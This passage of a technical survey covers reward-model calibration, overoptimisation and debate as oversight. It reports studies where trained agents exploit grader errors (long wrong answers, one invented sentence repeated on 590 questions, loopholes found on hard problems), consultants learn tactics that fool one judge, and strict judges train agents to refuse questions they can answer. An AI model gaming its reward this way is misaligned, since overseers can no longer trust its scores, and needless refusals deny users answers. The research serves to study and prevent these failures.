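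A second test by Kim and colleagues shows why the list of groups matters. They predicted voting rates in populations that they had made artificially different. When they used decision trees to search for miscalibrated groups, the corrected model handled differences that followed a decision tree but made considerable errors on differences that followed a smooth formula. Searching with linear regression worked well on the smooth differences.

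For language models, someone has to construct the groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) does this by clustering similar prompts and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A score that is calibrated overall could still be too low for questions about state capitals and too high for requests for academic citations, and the paper aims for scores that are right for both. It also limits overfitting, for example by applying one correction to all responses in a group that score below some value, so that each correction is based on more data. But an agent in training can change only its responses, not its prompts, so groups meant to protect a reward also need to be based on properties of responses, such as length, tone and format.

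### Questions the agent cannot choose

Unlike the fluency of its answer, the topic of a question is outside the agent's control. A grader that scores every algebra answer too low by the same amount therefore does no harm unless the agent can abstain for a fixed reward, in which case it abstains on algebra too often.

The agent can also save effort on some questions. Suppose careful work raises the chance of a right answer by 0.20, but makes the answer longer, so a length penalty subtracts 0.05 from the reward. If the grader is accurate on geometry, careful work there raises the reward by 0.15 after the penalty. If the grader's probability rises by only a fifth of the real improvement in algebra, careful work there adds 0.04, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops doing it there.

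### Twelve rejected answers

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what happens when a grader undervalues one kind of question and the agent can abstain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions in 814 runs, each using GRPO and 750 training questions. The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know".

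Yue and Vance used language models as judges to estimate the probability that each answer was correct, then applied a threshold to accept or reject it. With the threshold at 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the agents learned to answer every question. To teach the agents to abstain, Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of answers.

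Training with strict judges made the agents stop naming the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. The table shows the share of such capitals that each agent knew before training and refused to give afterwards. None of the questions about these capitals appeared in training.

| Grader | Qwen refused | Llama refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
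| Qwen3.5 judge, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 judge, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
| Answer key with random rejections, similar abstention rate | 18% | 54% |

The agents trained with the strictest version of this judge refused to name only 4% and 1% of the capitals of present-day states. They still knew the former-state capitals that they refused to name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the former-state capitals it had refused.

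The untrained agent correctly answered only twelve of the training set's questions about former-state capitals. With Llama as the agent, the strict judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96, and the threshold was 0.98.

To test whether these answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers and ran each setting twice.

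| Rejected, out of 12 | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Individual runs varied. With none of the twelve answers rejected, one Llama run abstained on 9% of questions about former-state capitals and the other on 54%. The effect was clearer with a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With that list, rejecting all twelve answers instead of accepting them raised Llama's abstention rate on former-state capitals from 5% to 90%. Its rate on other new questions stayed between 6% and 8%, so its overall abstention rate did not reveal the problem.

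The agents' refusal rates also differed more between groups than their judges' rejection rates did. A strict OLMo-2 judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day capitals. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state questions but only 5% of the present-day ones.

The harm extended beyond questions about former-state capitals. On new questions about which country a place is in, Llama declined to answer 83% of those it had been sure of and got right, averaged over four strict judges. It declined 42% with random rejections at a similar abstention rate, and 3% with the answer key.

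### Which errors spread to new questions

When a grader misjudged individual answers, the effect was mostly limited to those answers. In one set of runs, the grader used an arbitrary rule to accept 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the agents' wrong answers to the training questions, because the agents had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance. To compare several kinds of error, Yue and Vance divided each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

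| Grading error | Effect on new questions, relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary wrong answers accepted | 0.01 |
| Right answers rejected on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts more than others do | 0.09 |
| One strict judge's own rejections | 0.17–0.27 |
| Long wrong answers accepted | 0.67 |
| Right answers rejected on particular question types | 0.77–0.87 |

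A grader's error spreads to other questions when it depends on something the agent can recognise in a new question or control in its own answer. For example, rewarding length too highly affects every answer, whereas the agent can exploit an excessive reward for one wrong answer only on that question.

Bias towards length is common. Yue and Vance cite a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models favour surface features such as length. In all eight of Yue and Vance's own runs with a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, the agents learned to give long answers to new questions. The reward model in Wang and colleagues' experiments made the same kind of error when it overrated lists and stock advice.

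Without a KL penalty, such a habit can spread to most of an agent's answers. One agent trained with a Granite judge answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which the judge accepted. But a judge's preference for a style can also help. With the OLMo-2 judge, Llama switched to full sentences on one set of questions. Its answers doubled in length, and it corrected a third of its earlier mistakes. A preference for length is a grading error only to the extent that longer answers receive more reward than their accuracy justifies.

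The agents also did not learn the grader's accurate judgments about single answers. Agents trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model with a simple rule. The rule was to sample 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where the answers agreed least. Yue and Vance estimate that the grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

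That result suggested using a grader with no knowledge at all. Yue and Vance accepted an answer to a training question only if at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples had given it. On new questions, agents trained this way scored within 0.2 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, of agents trained with the answer key. They refused to name only 9% and 11% of the capitals of former states that they knew. The method did worse when the untrained model was overconfident, so choosing the cut-off still requires some labelled answers.

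### A jury with the same doubts

Combining judges removes errors that differ between them, but these judges made many of the same errors. Yue and Vance compared four judges, each from a different company or laboratory. When one strict judge rejected a right answer in the dataset that contained the capitals, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

A jury of five judges, deciding by majority vote, separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. But when Yue and Vance set it to accept only 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Trained with this jury, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Llama refused to name 95%. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two or four of the twelve answers, but they did not train the models with it.

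### What the thresholds contribute

The size of these losses depends on the thresholds. If the reward had been the judge's probability, "Rome" would have received 0.96, compared with 0.5 for abstaining. An agent with that reward gains by answering when it expects a score above 0.5, so the runs with the threshold at 0.5 are the closest comparison. In those runs, the agents refused at most 1% of questions about former-state capitals with three of the judges. With the OLMo-2 judge, Llama refused 12% and Qwen none.

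At a threshold of 0.5, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when it trained with the Qwen3.5 judge, compared with 11 when it trained with the answer key. Stricter thresholds reduced the wrong answers, but with some judges Llama began to refuse former-state capitals well before the strictest setting. When the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused an average of 42% of these capitals with Qwen3.5 and 38% with Mistral-Nemo, but only 3% with Gemma-4 and 7% with OLMo-2. Individual runs with Qwen3.5 and Mistral-Nemo ranged from 10% to 68%, so moderate strictness does cause a loss on average, but its size is hard to predict for any single agent.

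The experiments covered short factual answers and fairly small agents. Yue and Vance also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories. It is therefore still unknown whether agents lose whole categories in longer, open-ended work.

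## Does a grader stay calibrated while an agent is optimised against it?

A grader is calibrated only relative to some distribution of responses, and training the agent changes that distribution. Designers usually check a grader on responses from the base policy. If training then makes a rare kind of response common, that check may have included few or no examples of it.

Suppose the base policy gives a certain bad response once in 10,000 times, and the grader scores it 0.5 higher than all the others. A check of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it. At β = 20, KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(20 × 0.5), or about 22,000, so the optimal agent gives it 69% of the time.

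*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the relevant error as an average over the base policy's responses, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. Most of the weight can therefore fall on responses that rarely appear in a sample from the base policy. This is why some training methods keep updating the grader. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), for example, updates it using the real outcomes of highly rated proposals.

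### The first overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen agents get worse while their scores rose, but measuring this carefully would have taken too many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward.

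Gao and colleagues had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each of these, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

Simple formulas described the gain in gold reward. If d is the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain was close to

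- a√d − bd for best-of-N;
- √d × (a − b log √d) for PPO.

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The term a√d has the same form as the earlier approximation for small divergences, and the term with b describes the overoptimisation. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = 4 (about 150 draws) and returns to zero at d = 16 (about 24 million draws).

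Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

After the experiments, Gao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each reward model, multiplying its log-odds by the constant that best fitted the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. This rescaling never changes which response best-of-N picks, so the gold reward falls at the same N with or without it.

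Divergence from the base policy was a poor way to compare methods. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, though the two looked more alike at equal reward-model scores. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

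*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a general reason why an agent's distance from its base policy does not by itself predict exploitation of the grader. The agent can move far in a direction where the grader is accurate, or move slightly and make a nearby grader error common.

Gao and colleagues consider two causes for the gap between the scores and the gold reward. Random noise in the scores makes the gold reward rise more slowly than expected, as in the optimizer's curse. But if the noise is normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold reward still rises with the score, so such noise can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped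 helping.

### More data supports a little more optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training set size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold reward reachable with each reward model rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

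The theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. A policy with divergence d can do about as well as picking the best of e^d responses, but M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. The smaller of e^d and 2M limits the gain, which therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, d).

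This growth is very slow. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The theory also implies that the divergence should grow in line with log M, so a hundred times as much data supports only about 4.6 more units of divergence. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

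In this theory, true quality levels off but does not fall. The proof uses a grader whose score for each response is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the grader is calibrated by construction. The agent's average true reward then equals its average score, as in the earlier guarantee. Too little data can limit how much an agent improves, but quality falls only if the scores are wrong on average.

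### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a theory of the worst case. It models the reward as true quality plus an error and examines how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx). Stock market returns are a common example.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average reward without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. For a large threshold t, the agent can give responses with rewards above t in 1/t of its output. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, because each of these responses is worth at least t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the base policy's chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (not heavy-tailed).

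| Threshold t | Share of output changed | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, so a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. Almost all of the agent's output stays the same, so if the high rewards come from errors, its average quality stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

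A reward with an upper limit rules this out. A grader's probability can't exceed 1, so an agent rewarded with the probability itself can't raise its average reward without limit. Log-odds have no such cap. But a cap does not prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In the earlier example of disguised compliance, the reward was a probability, and true quality still fell from 0.91 to 0.35 during training.

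Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and none gave clear evidence of a heavy tail. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. An agent that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from the base policy, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Gao and colleagues, however, saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of quality, and the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones. This fits the rule that true quality falls when its covariance with the score is negative.

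### Only the top of the ranking matters

Best-of-N allows a more exact analysis. Take the base policy's responses to a prompt and let u be a response's score rank, the share of the others that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at rank u. Gui and colleagues use a formula for the average quality of the response that best-of-N picks, which they credit to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues:

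V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

A response at rank u wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). As N grows, the picks concentrate at the top of the ranking. At N = 64, the top 1% of responses account for 47% of the picks.

The formula depends only on ranks, so strictly increasing distortions, such as uniform overconfidence or compression, don't affect best-of-N. A badly calibrated grader can therefore still be ideal for best-of-N, and one with a small calibration error can be harmful.

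Suppose a grader gives the bottom 90% of responses a score of 0.5, the next 9% a score of 0.9 and the top 1% a score of 0.95. The first two scores are accurate, but only 20% of the responses in the top group are good. The grader's ECE on the base policy's responses is just 0.0075.

| N | Share of picks from the top 1% | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 53% |
| 4 | 4% | 61% |
| 16 | 15% | 72% |
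| 64 | 47% | 57% |
| 256 | 92% | 25% |

Quality falls here because Q turns down at the top. Gui and colleagues prove that this is the only way it can happen. An extra draw changes the result only if it outranks the best response so far. If Q never decreases, the new response is at least as good on average as the one it replaces, so drawing more never hurts. In symbols,

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u),

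where u^N is the chance that the first N draws all rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the next one ranks above it. If Q rises and then falls, V can change direction only once. A designer can then stop at the first N where one more draw does not help.

More generally, V can't have more turning points than Q. This revises the picture of a single hump-shaped curve. According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

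The formula also shows that a small test reveals little about a larger search. A flaw that affects only the top 0.01% of responses can change the accuracy of best-of-16 by at most 0.16 percentage points, but that of best-of-10,000 by up to 63 points. A pool of a few hundred responses per prompt can't rule out such a flaw.

### What different errors do to the top scores

Gui and colleagues study when Q starts to fall, using scores that equal true quality plus a random error. A very high score could come from a very good response or a very large error, and the error's distribution determines which is more likely.

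Suppose half of the answers are right. A right answer scores 1 plus an error, and a wrong answer scores 0 plus an error. The table gives the chance that an answer is right at each score. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the first column, a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 in the second, and a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom in the third. In the last column they are normal, with twice the standard deviation for wrong answers as for right ones.

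| Score | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Normal, noisier for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 73% | 55% | 0% |

A wrong answer needs an error one unit larger than a right answer to get the same score. With normal errors, that extra unit becomes less likely as the score rises, so the highest scores almost always belong to right answers. With Laplace errors, the extra unit always reduces the probability by the same factor, so accuracy levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the extra unit barely reduces the probability at high scores, so accuracy returns to that of a random response.

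Converting log-odds to probabilities removes the danger that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it does not help best-of-N in the heavy-tailed case because it does not change the ranking of the responses.

The last column shows that errors can cause harm without being heavy-tailed. If the grader is less reliable on bad responses, the highest scores go mostly to bad responses that it happened to overrate. Best-of-N can then do worse than choosing at random, even when the grader is right about most pairs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, quality fell even though the grader ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

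### How rare are downturns on real responses?

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Each prompt came with 32 responses. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were at least as accurate as the average response. In the other six, all involving code, they were less accurate.

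Only one of the six reward models showed a clear rise and then a fall in accuracy, which peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. But three others made the code worse from the start. With these, best-of-32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points less accurate than a single random response. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest.

Tests with a larger pool of answers gave similar results for mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each problem in two collections, and four reward models scored them. Accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. One reward model caused a clear fall of 6 points when it was given only the answers, but the change in input format may have contributed.

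Gui and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of the top-scoring responses, measured on half of the prompts, predicts where limiting N will help on the other half. This measure scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual measure, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, scored 0.97, so the new one was not clearly better. Its advantage is that it shows which values of N are risky. Limiting N accordingly raised accuracy by 9 points on the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point over all 65.

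These results are reassuring about moderate searches outside code. But they cover N only up to 32 or 256, so they don't show what happens with thousands of draws or prolonged training.

### A calibrated judge during training

Unlike best-of-N, which draws from a fixed base policy, reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy that writes the responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration throughout a reinforcement learning run. In their main experiment, described at the start, the judge's probability was the only reward. Qwen3-1.7B improved about as much with this reward as with the answer key, while random rewards made little difference.

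Agnihotri and Kapoor built the judge themselves by adding a trained output layer to a language model, so that it returns probabilities over a set of options. As a further control, they trained another agent with a judge that used the same language model, prompt and correction procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. They fitted the corrections for both judges on answers from four other models and did not change them during training. The answer key recorded whether each of the agent's 25,600 training answers was right.

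| | Their judge | Control judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the agent's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranked the only right answer of eight first | 59% | 52% |
| Agent's accuracy on MATH500 | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Both judges scored the agent's answers too low on average, and for the paper's own judge the gap between score and accuracy stayed almost constant for all 100 steps. If the agent had been learning to exploit that judge, its scores should have risen relative to its accuracy. The agent trained with the better-calibrated judge was also more accurate, but that difference is within the noise.

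This is the most direct evidence that a grader can stay roughly calibrated while an agent trains against it. However, the main runs used a single random seed and only mathematics problems. The ECE also pools answers from many prompts, so it doesn't measure the judge's calibration within each prompt.

Calibration did not hold up as well on hard problems. In a separate run of 50 steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the agent only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward also included partial credit for correct steps. The judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The agent scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for an agent trained on the same problems with the answer key. With only one run, this difference could be noise.

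A change in the share of right answers could explain errors in both directions. About 36% of the answers used to fit the correction were right. If that share falls to 17% while right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, Bayes' rule implies that a score of 0.50 should become 0.27. On the full set of problems, the agent was right more than 36% of the time, so the same correction would make its scores too low, which is what happened.

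Agnihotri and Kapoor call the judge overconfident on hard problems, but the error they report is a general inflation of its scores. Inflation that is equal for all answers to a prompt cancels out and does not misdirect the agent. The gap between right and wrong answers matters more. Right answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, partly because of the partial credit, so the gap was 0.32, compared with 1 under the answer key. A smaller gap should mainly slow learning, and the agent had made no clear progress after 25 steps and improved only in the second half of the run. The judge consistently marked 9% to 10% of wrong answers as correct, so there was no sign that the agent was learning to exploit it.

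The judge's probabilities were also too high for code. Among existing answers to the kind of coding problems Gui and colleagues used, only 74% of those it gave a raw probability above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. A judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss a case where the program fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train an agent on code, so it is unknown whether training would have made this error worse.

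### Which error does an agent exploit first?

An agent can learn to exploit a grading error only if it sometimes writes a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which error an agent will exploit first. They multiply how often the starting agent produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts that kind of answer. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers in each training step.

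For example, suppose each step uses 256 answers. If 4% of them are of one bad kind and the judge accepts half of these, the agent receives about five undeserved rewards per step. A second bad kind that makes up only 1% of the answers yields about two, even if the judge accepts 90% of them. Exposure therefore predicts that the agent will exploit the first kind, although the second fools the judge more often when it appears.

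Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 main runs, using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Seven different judges supplied the rewards as verdicts, not probabilities. The agent learned to exploit an error in 12 of the runs. In all 12, it first exploited the error with the highest exposure, which depends on both how often the agent produces an error and how often the judge accepts it. The error the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the error the agent produced most often came first in only two. Exposure also predicted the right error in six further runs, designed so that one of the two factors alone would predict the wrong one.

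The agent exploited the grader's errors only when it trained on hard problems. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem is often one of the few in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that answer a large advantage. In the early steps, this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The hard problems also came from a somewhat different mix of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

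The original model rarely made these errors by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds of bad answer that Lyu and colleagues studied, so they fine-tuned the agents to produce such answers before reinforcement learning began. In three control runs without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiments show which of several available errors an agent exploits first, but not how often agents discover errors by themselves.

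Exposure also predicts only the start of the process. In several runs, the agent first exploited one error and later switched to another that the judge accepted more often. This fits the difference between a short policy gradient run and the optimal KL-regularised policy. Early optimisation favours errors that the agent makes often, but strong optimisation increasingly favours whatever scores highest.

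For the same reason, a short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a longer run would also be free of it. If an agent makes a particular error in one of every 100,000 answers on average, there is a 77% chance that the error would not appear in any of the 25,600 answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run.

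## Does an opposing agent correct the distortion?

An opposing agent cancels a grader's general tendency to believe whoever is speaking, because both sides benefit from it equally. A bias towards an argument that only one side can make remains unless the other side can persuade the grader to discount that argument.

### Debate and consultancy as payoffs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other before a human judge in a zero-sum game. In the simplest version, the agents defend opposite answers to a question, and the judge (the grader in this setting) assigns a final probability p that the first answer is right. The first agent's reward is f(p) and the second's is f(1 − p), where f is the payoff function. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one agent argues alone and its reward depends on the judge's final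 probability for its answer.

The two agents' rewards always add up to 1 if the reward is the probability itself, and to 0 if it is the log-odds. If the reward is log p, the total varies, so the agents can have a common interest. With logarithms to base 2, each agent scores −1 when the judge is undecided at 0.5. Suppose both agents think a piece of evidence is equally likely to move the judge to 0.9 or to 0.1. Presenting it gives each agent an average score of −1.74, so both do better by leaving it out.

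A simple model shows which of the judge's errors an opponent cancels. In log-odds, the case for the right answer has strength 1 and the case for the wrong answer has strength −1. When an agent argues alone, the judge's log-odds for its answer equal the strength of its case plus any bias in its favour. When two agents argue, the judge's log-odds for an agent's answer equal that sum minus the same sum for its opponent. The table gives an agent's reward when f(p) = p and each bias is 3.

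| Judge's bias | Alone, right answer | Alone, wrong answer | Opposed, right answer | Opposed, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Believes whoever speaks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Overrates a claim that only the wrong side can make | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

A judge who believes whoever speaks does not reverse the agent's incentive, even in consultancy, because the bias raises the log-odds of both answers equally. But the bias shrinks the reward for being right from 0.46 to 0.10 and leads the judge to accept the wrong answer. Adding an opponent removes the bias completely.

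When both debaters use the same style, such as an assured tone, its effects on the verdict also cancel out. Each would still do worse without it, so training pushes both to adopt it.

A bias that helps only the wrong side reverses the incentive whenever it exceeds the real gap of 2 between the cases, with or without an opponent. An opponent helps only if it can reduce the bias, for example by showing the judge that the claim is false. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) say in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate rewards honesty as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

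### Human judges

Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that only they had read, and they could show the judge short quotations. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer (a proper scoring rule), minus 0.05 for each extra round. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's side. If the judge's final probability for the right answer was 0.8, the honest debater scored −0.32 and the dishonest one −2.32.

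Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the right answer half the time. The debates were about a third shorter. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the judges' errors in debates, and the consultant had obscured the evidence in 52% of their errors in consultancies. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as agents become more skilled. But the two methods did equally well when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants.

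The judges were fairly well calibrated in debates overall, but overconfident when they were nearly certain. Because log p is steep near 0, this overconfidence changes the loser's score much more than the winner's. Moving the judge from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.06 to the winner's score and subtracts 2.3 from the loser's. Nobody trained an agent on these scores, so the experiment shows how well people judge debates but not what an agent would learn from the scores.

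Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, with GPT-4o arguing both sides (debate) or one side (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate. In both settings, they were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

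Rahman and colleagues' results for each type of consultancy imply that judges sided with the consultant in about 73% of sessions. They did so 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% of the time when the consultant was wrong. An agent rewarded for winning would therefore succeed 21 percentage points more often by being right. In the debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a difference of 40 points. This matches the table's second row, where opposition strengthens an incentive that already favors being right.

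Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges it was 5 points, which could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate but did not improve after consultancy. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, as in the table's last row.

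### Training on the judge's probability

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama-3-8B to debate or to act as a consultant, again on stories that the judge could not read. They had to recalibrate the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, before using its probabilities as rewards. The probabilities it wrote were overconfident, and it sided with the consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers fine-tuned the judge on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, then took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name, which were better calibrated than the ones it wrote.

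They also compared three payoff functions. Against the debater trained on p, the one trained on log-odds won 42% of the time and the one trained on log p won 41%. The steeper payoffs may have done worse because they give more weight to small, noisy differences in the judge's most extreme scores. A win means only that the judge preferred that debater's case, so the comparison shows which payoff produced the most persuasive debater in this setting, and the differences were modest.

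Debate training made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the debaters' reward depended only on winning. Consultancy training made the consultant more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues then varied how the judge heard the two sides to find out where debate's advantage came from.

| What the judge considered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
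| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Two opposite consultants' cases, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposite consultants' cases, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Averaging two opposite consultancies corrects for a judge who believes whoever speaks. In the second row of the earlier table, such a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 after hearing its advocate and 0.12 after hearing the other side. The average, 0.55, favours the right answer. Most of the advantage of debate thus came from hearing both sides. There was little sign that rebuttals mattered, since one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts.

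Opposition also changed what the agents learned. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. To test whether the agents had learned to exploit one particular judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed their arguments to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The debaters' success with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more tactics than the debaters that worked only on the judge that rewarded them.

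### Adding a critic

In these reading tasks, a debater can help the judge by quoting text that the judge has not seen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by using programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it.

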